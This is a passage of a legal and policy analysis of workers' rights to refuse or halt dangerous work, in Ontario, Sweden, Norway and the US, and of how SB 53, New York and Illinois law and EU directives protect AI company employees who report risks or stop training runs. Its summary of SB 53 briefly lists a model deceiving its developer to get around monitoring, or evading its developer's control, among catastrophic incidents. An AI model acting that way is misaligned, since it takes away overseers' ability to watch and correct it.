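Every Canadian province gives workers a statutory right to refuse dangerous work. Ontario's covers danger to another worker as well as to the person refusing, and doesn't require the threat of death or serious injury that OSHA's rule does. A refusal there goes through these stages:

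1. The worker tells a supervisor, who must investigate promptly with a worker representative present. The worker waits somewhere safe nearby.
2. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the job dangerous, they can keep refusing, and an inspector from the provincial labor ministry must investigate.
3. Until the inspector decides, the employer may give the worker other tasks. It may also offer the refused job to someone else, but must tell that person about the refusal in front of a worker representative, according to IUOE Local 793's *Work Refusal* (2014), a guide from a union of equipment operators.
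4. The inspector decides whether the circumstances are "likely to endanger" the worker or anyone else. If they aren't, the worker has to go back and the employer needn't change anything, as PressProgress, a Canadian news site, reported.

Ontario's labor board treats workers as at work, and therefore owed wages, while the employer investigates. Their right to pay is less certain while they wait for the inspector. A worker who suffers a reprisal can complain to the board, and the employer must then prove that it didn't retaliate, whereas under section 11(c) the worker's side has the burden of proof.

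The duty to tell the next worker is a modest rule, but under it any replacements in *Whirlpool* would first have heard, in front of a witness, that two colleagues had refused the work.

The best-known figures come from the first months of the pandemic. Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met* reports that the ministry received 172 refusal notices in March 2020, 65 in April and 29 in May, and had upheld one refusal related to COVID-19. A law firm's article, *Majority of Canadians’ Work Refusal Claims Being Denied Amid COVID-19*, counts 278 refusals over the virus from March to June, of which the ministry denied 277.

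These numbers probably understate how often workers' refusals succeed, because they exclude the ones that succeeded soonest. Employers have to try to resolve a refusal themselves first, and the ministry says they often succeed, so its inspectors mainly see the disputes that are left. The ministry also said it would treat the issue behind a rejected refusal as a complaint, so a rejection didn't necessarily close the matter. The law protects a worker who had reasonable grounds even if the inspector disagrees.

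Inspectors may still have applied the test too strictly. A union official named Bondy told PressProgress that many of his union's refusals failed because they didn't meet the ministry's reading of "likely to endanger". The right also depends on current conditions at a particular job, which made it hard to apply to the virus. Hospital and care-home staff, who were among the most exposed, have a narrower right. They can't refuse over a danger inherent in their work, or if refusing would directly endanger someone else.

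The monthly pattern is more useful than the single success for testing the precondition claim. The statute was the same in May as in March, so it can't explain why notices fell by about five-sixths. By May, many workplaces had closed, others had brought in precautions, and people may have noticed that inspectors were rejecting refusals. Even in March, 172 notices were very few for a province with more than six million workers and a frightening new disease.

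### Sweden and Norway: one representative can stop the job for everyone

In Sweden and Norway, safety representatives have the power to halt a job for everybody. Other workers don't have this power.

Swedish workplaces that regularly have five or more workers must have a safety representative. The local union normally appoints one, and workers choose their own only if no union has a collective agreement there. Under chapter 6, section 7 of the Work Environment Act, the representative may stop a job that poses an immediate and serious danger to workers' life or health if the employer won't fix it at once. The section also covers people working alone. On a form reproduced in Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), the representative must record the danger, what might happen if the job continued, any suggested fix, and whether management was consulted beforehand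 and what it replied.

An employer that disagrees can ask the regulator, Arbetsmiljöverket, to rule on the stop, but work stays stopped until it does. The representative isn't liable for the losses, and the employer may not give a representative worse pay or conditions for acting as one. The section on stops doesn't cover other workers' wages, but under general employment law an employer usually still has to pay people who are ready to work, even if it can't use them.

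In Norway, similarly, a safety representative elected by the workers may stop work over an immediate danger to life or health until the labor inspectorate decides whether it can continue. Representatives may stop only as much work as they think necessary, and they aren't liable for the cost. Slides for the scaffolding trade from Norsk Industri (2018), an employers' federation, list two other ways a job can stop. The inspectorate can stop it when danger is imminent, and workers must stop in some circumstances, chiefly when they think work can't continue without danger to life or health.

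| | Ontario | Sweden | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can halt the work | Any worker, for their own task | A safety representative, for everyone | A safety representative, for everyone; each worker must also break off dangerous work |
| What happens to the job meanwhile | The employer may offer it to someone who knows of the refusal | It stays stopped | It stays stopped |
| Who settles a dispute | Labor ministry inspector | Arbetsmiljöverket | Labor inspectorate |
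| Who pays the idle workers | The employer while it investigates; less certain afterwards | Usually the employer | Usually the employer |
| Recorded halts | 266 notices, March to May 2020 | 112 disputed stops in 2025 | There seems to be no published national count |

The important difference from US offshore rules is that in all three of these systems, a public official settles the dispute when the two sides can't agree. Under BSEE's rule, someone the operator chose decides when drilling restarts.

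Sweden publishes the most detailed figures. This table, from Arbetsmiljöverket's annual report for 2025, compares work stoppages with the two ways of reporting a danger to the regulator without stopping work.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops referred to the regulator | 103 | 103 | 90 | 76 | 112 |
| Inspections after such stops | 62 | 47 | 39 | 31 | 51 |
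| Representatives' requests for the regulator to step in | 606 | 485 | 523 | 424 | 469 |
| Tips from workers about their own workplace | 6,651 | 6,117 | 5,633 | 6,738 | 9,047 |

In 2025 the regulator received about 80 tips from workers for every stop. Stops are rarer partly because, unlike tips, they require immediate and serious danger and can't be confidential.

Stops are rare even among safety representatives, who have the power to call them. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the government on how to recruit more representatives, uses union figures to put their number at about 96,000. Over the five years in the table, there was about one recorded stop a year for every thousand representatives. The true rate is higher, since employers refer a stop to the regulator only when they dispute it.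 Nobody counts the stops that employers accept, or the hazards they fix because a representative threatened to stop the job.

These tables don't show how many stops the regulator upheld. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because in many cases the regulator gets the two sides to work out a solution together and then makes no decision. There were fewer than half as many inspections as stops over the period because of these cases and because the regulator makes some decisions from documents and phone calls.

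Care and social services accounted for 36 of the 112 stops in 2025 and education for 19. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and indoor conditions. Tips, however, come mainly from construction. Building workers, many of them on short jobs for subcontractors, may dare to report hazards but not to stop work. Construction firms may also accept more stops without a dispute. The regulator's table doesn't list construction separately, so the figures aren't enough to test either explanation.

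Representatives have strong legal protection, but people still worry about taking the role. For its recruitment report, Arbetsmiljöverket commissioned six focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organizations. The groups from LO, the blue-collar union confederation, described fear of falling out with managers and colleagues. They thought people at work could see a representative as a troublemaker, and that someone in an insecure job might feel that volunteering put their employment at risk. The white-collar unions also named insecure employment as an obstacle. Employers' groups mentioned conflict and the role's poor image. In the eight years to 2020, the number of representatives in LO unions fell by about 15%, from 64,400 to 54,500, though the report doesn't attribute the decline to fear.

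Even where the law forbids employers from punishing representatives, an agency worker can reasonably suspect that the next contract will go to someone less outspoken.

### Injuries under stronger and weaker protection

None of the evidence so far compares workers who have legal protection with similar workers who don't. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) comes closest, by using differences in when American states adopted protections. The main protection is the public policy exception to at-will employment, which one state had in 1970, 15 had by 1980 and 42 had by 1990.

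The study compares each state's injury rate before and after adoption with the rates in states that hadn't yet changed their law. Its main measure is the number of OSHA inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers, divided by employment. This is a better measure than ordinary injury reports, because deaths are hard to hide, while injury reports could rise simply because protected workers feel freer to file them.

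Injuries fell by about 13% after a state adopted the exception. The fall began in the year of adoption, grew the following year and lasted for at least five years. Before adoption, injury rates in these states hadn't been moving differently from rates in other states, which makes it less likely that the adopting states were already getting safer. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the spread of the exception explains about 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

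Statutes did less to reduce injuries than court rulings did. State laws protecting whistleblowers were associated with about 8% fewer injuries in the simplest comparison, but the result wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Laws against firing people for claiming workers' compensation had no detectable effect. The likely reason is that workers can win punitive damages under the public policy exception but not under most of the statutes. Statutes with heavier penalties also reduced injuries more. This suggests that section 11(c) is a weak deterrent, because employers face no fines under it, as the study points out.

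The study measures injuries, so it doesn't directly show whether workers halted work more often. The protections mainly covered claiming compensation and reporting violations, and a state court wouldn't necessarily have protected someone who refused dangerous but lawful work. Injuries could have fallen without any additional halts, because employers who can't silence workers have more reason to fix hazards. The study found that compliance with safety rules improved, which fits this explanation.

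Bozos and colleagues, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, found a similar pattern with anti-SLAPP statutes, which protect people from lawsuits meant to punish them for speaking out. The study compared workplaces of the same company in states with and without such a statute, so differences between companies, such as better safety policies, can't explain the result. Injuries fell soon after a state adopted a statute, and fell further where the statute was stronger. But these laws again protect speaking rather than stopping work, and they protect against lawsuits more than against being fired.

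Together, the two studies provide decent evidence that legal protection reduces injuries, but much less evidence about whether it makes workers stop a job.

### Unions, inspectors and the law arrive together

Comparisons between countries provide even weaker evidence. Roughly two-thirds of Swedish employees belong to a union, compared with about one in ten in the United States. Swedish unions appoint most of the representatives and support them in disputes, and the regulator reviews a stoppage if the employer contests it. If Swedish workers halt dangerous work more often than Americans do, any of these differences could be the cause, and nobody has the American figures needed to check whether they do.

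Managers differ too. In 2025, the regulator Havtil asked Norwegian offshore workers whether they could get support and help from their immediate manager when they needed it. The average answer was 2.0 on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst (*Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet*, 2026). A worker with a supportive manager may stop a job without thinking about the law. Norwegian law hasn't made the work feel safe either, as about 44% of respondents were afraid of falling objects at least several times every six months.

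The American study can partly separate the effect of unions from that of the law, because the same legal change applied to employers with and without unions. The exception reduced injuries considerably more among unionized employers, and less in states whose "right-to-work" laws weaken unions. Johnson and colleagues argue that unions tell workers what their rights are and help them file claims, which makes the threat of a claim more credible. If that's right, a country that copies the Swedish or Ontario statute can't expect the same result. The same protection would probably have less effect at AI companies, where unions are rare, than in a unionized plant.

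Accidents can also influence the laws. Legislators often strengthen protection after a disaster, as the House tried to do in 2010, so the laws may appear first in the most dangerous industries and therefore look ineffective. Or a state with an existing focus on safety may pass better laws and have fewer accidents for other reasons. The court rulings in the American study avoid much of this problem because judges can act only when a suitable case arrives.

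US offshore drilling could provide a cleaner test, because BSEE's stop-work rule applies on every rig but the Seaman's Protection Act applies only on some. Two crews could therefore do the same job under the same stop-work rule while the Act protects only one from retaliation. Operators must record each decision to resume work, so a researcher could count the stops on both kinds of rig, but no one seems to have done so.

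### What the evidence supports

Legal protection is almost certainly not a strict precondition for halting work. Kenneth Prill, the nonunion driver in *Meyers Industries*, refused to drive although labor law didn't protect him. He may have mistakenly believed that it did.

Legal protection alone does not seem to be enough to make workers halt when they should. Crews keep working because customers need water or no other crew is free. Swedish unions struggle to fill a role that comes with legal immunity. Formal halts are also rare in Sweden and Ontario, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since a good law might make halts rare by persuading employers to fix hazards sooner.

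The evidence favors the remaining, middle view, though only moderately. On this view, some people will stop a job without protection, but nobody should count on it. Gas workers said that job security affects whether they stop work. Swedish unions said that insecure jobs discourage people from taking the role that carries the power to stop work. Injuries fell where firing someone in retaliation became expensive.

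A skeptic could object that none of this shows a protected worker halting a job that an unprotected worker would have let continue. A researcher who spent months watching people stop work found that the organization's habits made it easy. The skeptic would conclude that an employer who wants more halts should make them easy and routine, and that the law is irrelevant.

This is a good argument about workplaces like the water utility, where a stopped job usually meant that another crew did it later, so managers had little reason to punish anyone. On a drilling rig, or partway through an expensive training run, a stop can cost the employer a great deal, and a manager who has always tolerated stops may not tolerate that one. The law matters most for these rare and costly halts, which researchers have studied least.

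## State and European law for AI company employees

American state laws written for AI companies since 2025 protect employees who report danger, but none mentions employees who refuse to start a training run or who stop one. Those employees have to rely on older, more general laws, and how much protection they get depends mostly on where they work.

### SB 53's protections for employees

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers to publish safety information and adds employee protections to the Labor Code in sections 1107 to 1107.2. The ban on retaliation in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some further duties apply only to large frontier developers,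 which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies have probably passed it since, because computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total.

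The ban protects "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

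It isn't clear how many people this definition covers. On a broad reading, much of the company might qualify, since even a security engineer who guards the model weights is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk of theft. On a narrow reading, only the team that works on catastrophic risk would. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but that the courts may have to decide. An engineer who keeps training runs going, and so has the most direct power to stop one, might or might not be covered.

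**What they can report.** The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

- A catastrophic risk from the developer's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
- The developer has violated the part of SB 53 on publishing and reporting safety information.

Protection for reporting a danger was new. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of law, and a dangerous AI model might not break any law.

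Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. For employees, though, the definition covers any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including models trained with less computing than the 10^26 threshold.

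An employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The list of recipients leaves out journalists, the public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, to which companies must report critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who told that office about a violation of law.

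Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send whoever made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and every quarter it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. The anonymity may offer little protection. If only covered employees can use the channel, there are few possible authors, and the law doesn't forbid the company to look for the right one. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fires them.

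**Proof, lawsuits and fees.** SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test. The developer can defend itself by proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same "for legitimate, independent reasons". Employees can sue without waiting for an agency, and a court can order the developer to pay a winning employee's attorney's fees.

The provision on injunctions may be the most valuable. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from using their rights, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The order could in principle put a fired employee back at work early in the case, as temporary reinstatement does for miners. It would also avoid the doubts about enforcement that affect OSHA's preliminary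 orders. The developer can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

### Criticisms of SB 53

SB 53 protects only employees, although earlier drafts also covered contractors. SB 1047, a broader AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on serious risks. AI companies often hire outsiders to run safety evaluations and to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so SB 53 leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

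California law narrows the gap slightly. The state's Labor Code presumes, with many exceptions, that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, so a full-time contractor for one AI company might well qualify. Section 1102.5 also treats a business that gets workers through a staffing agency as an employer, so an agency worker at an AI company could rely on that section, at least for violations of law. Neither rule helps the staff of an independent evaluation firm, because they are employees of that firm and not of the AI company.

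The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to meet the law's threshold, and that a model that killed hundreds of people in separate incidents might not meet it either. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, whatever its scale. Defenders of the law can reply that it was written for catastrophes. An employee needs only reasonable cause for a belief, not a precise forecast, but risks from new models are hard to quantify. An employee who can't tell whether a failure would kill thirty people or three hundred can't easily tell whether the law applies.

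**Penalties.** An employer that retaliates owes a civil penalty of at most $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. The retaliation penalty is trivial to such a company, but the employee can also recover damages and legal fees. California courts let workers sue separately when a firing violates public policy, and those claims can bring punitive damages. Public enforcement is the main weakness, because the state has little to threaten a company with if the employee doesn't sue.

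**Families.** The institute also criticizes SB 53 for not protecting relatives, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. The new sections do not protect them, but section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish an employee for being "a family member" of someone who engaged in acts that section protects. An employee therefore has some protection if their spouse reports a violation of law, but apparently none if the spouse reports a danger that breaks no law.

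An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous training run can't count on any official being able to stop it. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and no federal agency's authority over these risks is established.

### Whether SB 53 protects halting

It doesn't, at least not directly. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation "for disclosing" information, and it never mentions refusing or stopping work.

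An employee who refuses will usually explain why. If a covered employee tells a manager that they won't start a run because test results suggest the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the explanation is probably a protected disclosure, even if the manager has already seen the results. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that telling employers something they already know can be a disclosure under section 1102.5.

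The company would then say that it fired the employee for refusing an assignment, not for the explanation. That defense depends on what "legitimate, independent reasons" means. The employee can argue that a refusal based on the same danger isn't independent of the disclosure. The company can argue that it would have fired anyone who declined to start a run, whatever they said about it, and would need to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The company's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the Legislature had already protected refusals in section 1102.5, which SB 53 mentions repeatedly, and could have done the same in SB 53.

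An employee who shuts down a run without explanation gets nothing from SB 53, because they haven't disclosed anything.

### Refusing to break the company's own safety framework

A less direct argument may protect some refusals. Under subdivision (c) of the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), employers may not punish anyone for "refusing to participate" in something that "would result in a violation" of a state or federal statute, or of a regulation at any level of government. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which they describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The argument combines the two:

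1. The employer is a large frontier developer, so state law requires it to comply with its framework.
2. The framework contains a definite commitment, such as a promise not to release a model until certain safeguards are in place.
3. The employee's task would break that commitment, which would violate SB 53.
4. The employee declines the task, and the company retaliates.
5. The employee sues under section 1102.5(c). The judge decides whether the task would have violated the law, and the jury decides whether the refusal contributed to the punishment.
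6. If it did, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

Every employee of the company can use this argument, including those who fall outside the definition of "covered employee." SB 53 expressly preserves rights under section 1102.5. However, no court seems to have ruled on the argument, and it could fail at several points.

**The employee has to be right.** This rule comes from the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019). Patrick Nejadian was a county health official who supervised approvals of septic systems. After a wildfire destroyed houses in Tujunga Canyon, he refused to let some owners rebuild with their old systems because he believed this violated "the Code". His managers approved the projects instead. He said the county then lowered his performance rating and ignored his requests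 for a transfer. A jury awarded him almost $300,000 on this claim and a related one.

The appeals court threw out the award. It held that the employee must identify a specific activity and a specific rule, and that the judge must then decide whether the activity would have broken the rule. Nejadian had mostly referred to "the Code" in general. The plumbing rules he relied on allowed exceptions for buildings destroyed by fire, and the county's lawyers had reviewed the policy.

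An AI engineer could easily end up in the same position. The company's lawyers will probably have looked at the framework before a major training run, and the framework may allow exceptions that the engineer doesn't know about.

Employees who are mistaken about the law are much better protected when they report a practice than when they refuse to take part in it. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), the standard jury instruction in these cases, requires only "reasonable cause to believe" for a report but an actual violation for a refusal. In a case decided on appeal in 2025, an employee named Contreras had complained of a violation of the Equal Pay Act, and the trial judge overturned the jury's verdict for him because Contreras had misunderstood the Act. The appeals court restored the claim, according to CDF Labor Law (2025), and wrote that an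 employee may be mistaken about the law, the facts or both. He did need "some legal foundation for his suspicion", according to the ruling as quoted in Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. If Contreras had refused to take part in the pay practice instead of reporting it, his claim would have failed because of his mistake.

**Frameworks can be vague.** SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" subjects such as risk thresholds and safeguards, but doesn't require firm promises. A framework may also leave the final decision to the company's leaders, as OpenAI's does. If they go ahead against the advice of the internal safety group, they might still be complying with the framework, and an engineer who refused to carry out their decision would have no violation to cite.

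**Companies can change their frameworks.** A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording appears to let it publish after making the change, so an employee could refuse a task based on a commitment that the company dropped two weeks earlier. A change made after the refusal should matter less, because the question is whether the task would have been a violation when the employee refused it. The company would also have to justify the change publicly, which makes it awkward to rewrite a framework just to win an employment dispute.

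The violation may be in something other than the employee's own task. Suppose a company skips an evaluation that its framework requires and then tells an engineer to continue training the model. The company could argue that skipping the evaluation was the violation and that the engineer's task was lawful. To rebut this, the engineer would need the framework to prohibit further training until the evaluation is done.

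**Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for violating a framework.** A company might therefore argue that a fired employee can't ask a judge to rule on its compliance. This is probably the weakest objection, because the employee would be suing for retaliation under section 1102.5, which covers violations of any state statute and doesn't exclude those that only the attorney general enforces.

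SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and the federal government, which could matter for military work.

Some refusals would have a stronger legal basis, because certain duties in SB 53 are more definite than a framework is likely to be. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who declines to release a model because nobody has published the report, or who refuses to write a misleading safety summary, can point to a specific duty. These refusals could delay a release but not a training run, since SB 53 doesn't require any report before training starts.

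California's Section 1102.5(c) protects employees who refuse "to participate". That covers an engineer who declines to continue their own work, but ending a run that other people are working on goes beyond refusing to participate. In California, as under most federal statutes, an engineer who stops work for everyone would have to rely on having also reported the problem. So would an engineer who refuses and turns out to be wrong about the framework. For both, the most useful protection would be a written report to a manager, made at the time.

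### Physically hazardous work in California

California's rule on dangerous work is narrower in some ways than the argument from frameworks, but much better established. Section 6311 of the California Labor Code bars employers from laying off or discharging an employee for refusing work that would violate the Labor Code or a workplace safety standard, if the violation would create "a real and apparent hazard" to the employee or fellow employees.

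California's refusal statute is more generous than OSHA's refusal rule. The hazard doesn't have to threaten death or serious injury, danger to a coworker counts, and the worker can sue for lost wages without waiting for a government agency. However, the work must violate a safety law, though a violation of the Labor Code's general requirement that workplaces be safe is enough. Worksafe's *Understanding the Right to Refuse Unsafe Work in California* (2020), a guide from a worker-safety group, describes the statute as protecting a worker who "knows or believes" that the work is illegal. The statute's wording is that the law "will be violated", so it may not protect a worker who is wrong about the law.

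Section 6311 would cover a technician who refuses to work on live electrical equipment in a data center, or a researcher told to handle pathogens without proper equipment. It wouldn't cover an employee who refuses to train a model because the model might harm the public. An employee also couldn't base a Section 6311 claim on a framework violation, since the framework duty is in the Business and Professions Code and protects the public rather than coworkers.

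### New York

New York protects employees who refuse to work on a dangerous model better than California does. The protection comes from Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, which applies to employers generally, rather than from the state's AI law. Since an amendment took effect in 2022, Section 740 has protected employees who report an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe violates the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity, policy or practice".

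"Any such activity" most naturally means an activity that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or dangerous. If so, a New York engineer can refuse to work on a model because of the danger it poses to the public. They don't need to identify a violation of a law or framework, and a reasonable mistake doesn't defeat the claim. The danger needn't be imminent or threaten 50 people, but it must be "specific". A general worry about advanced AI wouldn't be enough, though evidence from the company's own tests of what a particular model can do might be.

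Section 740 requires employees to try to raise a problem with a supervisor before disclosing it to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. The text doesn't require this step before a refusal. The section also covers individual independent contractors who have no employees, including outside testers, whom SB 53 leaves out.

Employees have two years to sue and can have a jury trial. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful, malicious or wanton retaliation, punitive damages. Section 740 makes retaliation harder to prove than SB 53 does. It doesn't contain the contributing-factor test, and employers have a defense if they punished the employee on other grounds, which they don't have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A court can also make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had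 no basis in law or fact.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds no protection for employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the original text with one modeled on SB 53, and the new text takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the new text, leaves out SB 53's provisions for employees. The official list of sections in the New York General Business Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes none on retaliation.

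The omission matters less than it would in another state, because the Act doesn't limit rights under existing law, and section 740 remains in force. The Act could even strengthen the protection for refusing work. It requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so from 2027 a New York engineer could refuse a task that they reasonably believe would violate their employer's framework. The RAISE Act creates no private right of action, but the engineer would sue under section 740, which does.

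Neither law covers a stop-work order. An engineer who ended a run for the whole team could argue that doing so was an objection, since section 740 protects objecting as well as refusing. A court might accept that argument if the engineer had only called for a halt, but it seems less likely to treat cutting off other people's work as an objection.

### Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the third state law on frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027. The duties to comply with a frontier AI framework and to pay for independent audits take effect a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

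Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's SB 53. It uses the same definition of a covered employee, protects the same two kinds of disclosure, and requires the same anonymous channel. Employees can also report to the state's emergency management agency, which SB 53 doesn't list as a recipient. Like SB 53, it doesn't mention refusing or stopping work.

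The drafters didn't copy the enforcement provisions. Section 20 has no contributing-factor test, injunctions or attorney's fees. Under another section, nothing in the Act creates a private right of action, and retaliation isn't among the violations for which the attorney general can seek penalties. On its own, the Act forbids retaliation but provides no way to punish it or compensate the employee.

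The Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts from public records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but reports are made under section 20, and section 30 covers how the Act relates to other laws. Read literally, the exemption covers no employee reports. A court would probably read it as the legislature must have intended, but an employee deciding whether to report might not want to depend on that.

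Employees in Illinois will therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law leaves in place. Since January 2025, the amended act has covered reports of "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" as well as violations of law. According to the National Law Review, employees can sue under the act, the attorney general can enforce it, and the remedies include a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee.

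That Act also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity out of a "good faith belief" that doing so would break state or federal law, in a section reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain refusals prohibited*. An Illinois employee who honestly misreads the company's framework could therefore still win, while a California employee who made the same mistake would lose. But the Illinois section covers only refusals over illegality, so an employee who refuses purely because of danger to the public would have to rely on New York's law. Until the framework duty begins in 2028, breaking a framework won't by itself violate Illinois law.

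An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The enacted law doesn't, and California's legislature made much the same choice.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them. That may be true of what companies publish, but protection for employees generally depends on the law of the place where they work. If two engineers on the same training run, one in San Francisco and one in New York, refused the same task for the same reason, only the one in New York might have a claim.

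### The European Union

The EU also has separate laws protecting reporting and halting work. Its whistleblower directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of that Act, starting August 2, 2026. Directives take effect through national law, so a fired employee would sue under the law of a member state, which may be more generous than the directive requires.

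The directive covers more people than SB 53 does. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, trainees, former workers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Whoever reports needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and they can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Once they show that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had other, justified reasons.

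The directive protects only reports that concern a breach of the law, so it has no equivalent of SB 53's protection for reporting a lawful catastrophic risk. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an employee who thinks a company is ignoring such a risk can usually describe the problem as a breach. The directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly violating them.

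The directive doesn't protect employees for refusing or stopping work, because it defines retaliation as harmful treatment "prompted by internal or external reporting or by public disclosure". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, has the same limit. The signatories promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, but the promise doesn't cover people who stop work because of such a risk.

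The EU protected workers who stop dangerous work long before it regulated AI. Article 8 of Directive 89/391, the 1989 directive on safety and health at work, requires employers to let workers stop work and leave when they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Employers may not put them at a disadvantage for leaving. This is close to the OSHA refusal rule and has the same drawback for AI, because it covers only immediate danger at the workplace.

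Another paragraph of Article 8 goes further and requires that workers be able to take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences of serious and imminent danger to their own safety "and/or that of other persons" when they can't reach their immediate superior. They may not suffer for taking those steps "unless they acted carelessly or there was negligence on their part". The paragraph doesn't limit the steps to leaving or to the worker's own task, so they could include shutting down a machine that other people are using. This wording might protect a night-shift engineer who can't reach a manager by phone and cuts off a model that is attacking a hospital's computers.

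Such a case would be hard to win. The directive is about safety at work, and a court could decide that "other persons" means people at or near the workplace. The protection also ends as soon as a superior is available, even if the superior says to carry on. A training run that might produce a dangerous model months later doesn't involve imminent danger. Still, apart from the Energy Department's rule for its contractors, the directive comes closer than any of the American laws to giving an individual worker a legally protected power to stop a job for everyone.

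Employees in the United States also can't rely on most of these protections. A European office of an AI company has to follow the law of its host country, but an engineer in San Francisco who reports a breach of the AI Act to Brussels would have difficulty using a European statute to get a California job back. Section 1102.5 might not help either, because it covers violations of federal, state and local law and doesn't mention foreign law.

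| Law | Who can use it | Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Refusing work | Stopping work for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | No | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | No | Yes, if the task would really break the law | No |
| California, section 6311 | Employees generally | No | Yes, if the work breaks safety law and endangers workers | No |
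| New York, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Yes | Yes, on a reasonable belief that the activity is illegal or endangers the public | Probably not |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody; it has no employee provisions | No | No | No |
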